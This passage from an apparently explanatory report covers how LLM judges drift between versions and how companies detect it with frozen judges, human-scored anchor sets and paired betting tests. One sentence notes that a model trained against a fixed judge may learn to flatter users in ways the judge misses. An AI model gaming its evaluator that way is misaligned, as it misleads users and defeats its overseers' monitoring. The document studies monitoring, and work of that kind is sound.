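*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was much more harmful. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read only a few of its reviews might not have noticed the fault.

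The right response depends on how the scores have changed. If all the scores have shifted but kept their order, the company can convert old scores to the new scale. If the order has changed, no conversion can recover the new one, so the company has to score the old answers again with the new judge. If most answers now get the same score, the company should not use the new judge for that task. Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 scores to distinguish these cases before the new judge is put into use.

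### Frozen judges and human-scored anchors

The simplest protection is to keep the same judge. Kaplan points out that a fixed judge's errors largely cancel when it compares two versions of a model. If the judge misses 30% of flattering answers, a rise from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 7% to 14%, which is still a doubling. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions. If the developer also uses that judge in training, the model may learn to flatter users in ways the judge misses, in which case the errors would no longer cancel.

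Freezing a judge means keeping its weights, instructions and settings unchanged. A company that relies on another provider's hosted judge may not be able to do this. A frozen judge will also eventually be worse than newer ones and may not recognise new kinds of misbehaviour. Kaplan recommends storing every answer so that a better judge can score the whole history later. The company then pays to score old answers again, but all the scores are on one scale.

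A company can use an anchor set to detect changes in a judge it can't freeze. People score a fixed collection of answers once, and the current judge scores the same answers at regular intervals. Because the answers and human scores stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. If users' conversations start getting worse scores while the anchor scores stay the same, the product or its users have probably changed.

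*Who Drifted* automates this comparison with two betting tests, one on the product's scores and one on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the product test does, the method attributes the change to the judge. When the researcher replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When stricter scoring instructions made the product appear to get worse, it was right in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 answers.

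The waiting period delays the response to real faults. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge, so the company must fix the judge before it can tell whether the product is also at fault. Using a cheap judge for every answer and an expensive one for a sample, the monitor cost about 64% as much as using the expensive judge for everything. A less sensitive version cost 21% as much.

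People also have to score the anchors, and the set has to resemble the answers that the judge normally sees. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially assembled anchor set, but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, which could be due to chance. Correcting all scores by the larger figure would have introduced a new error.
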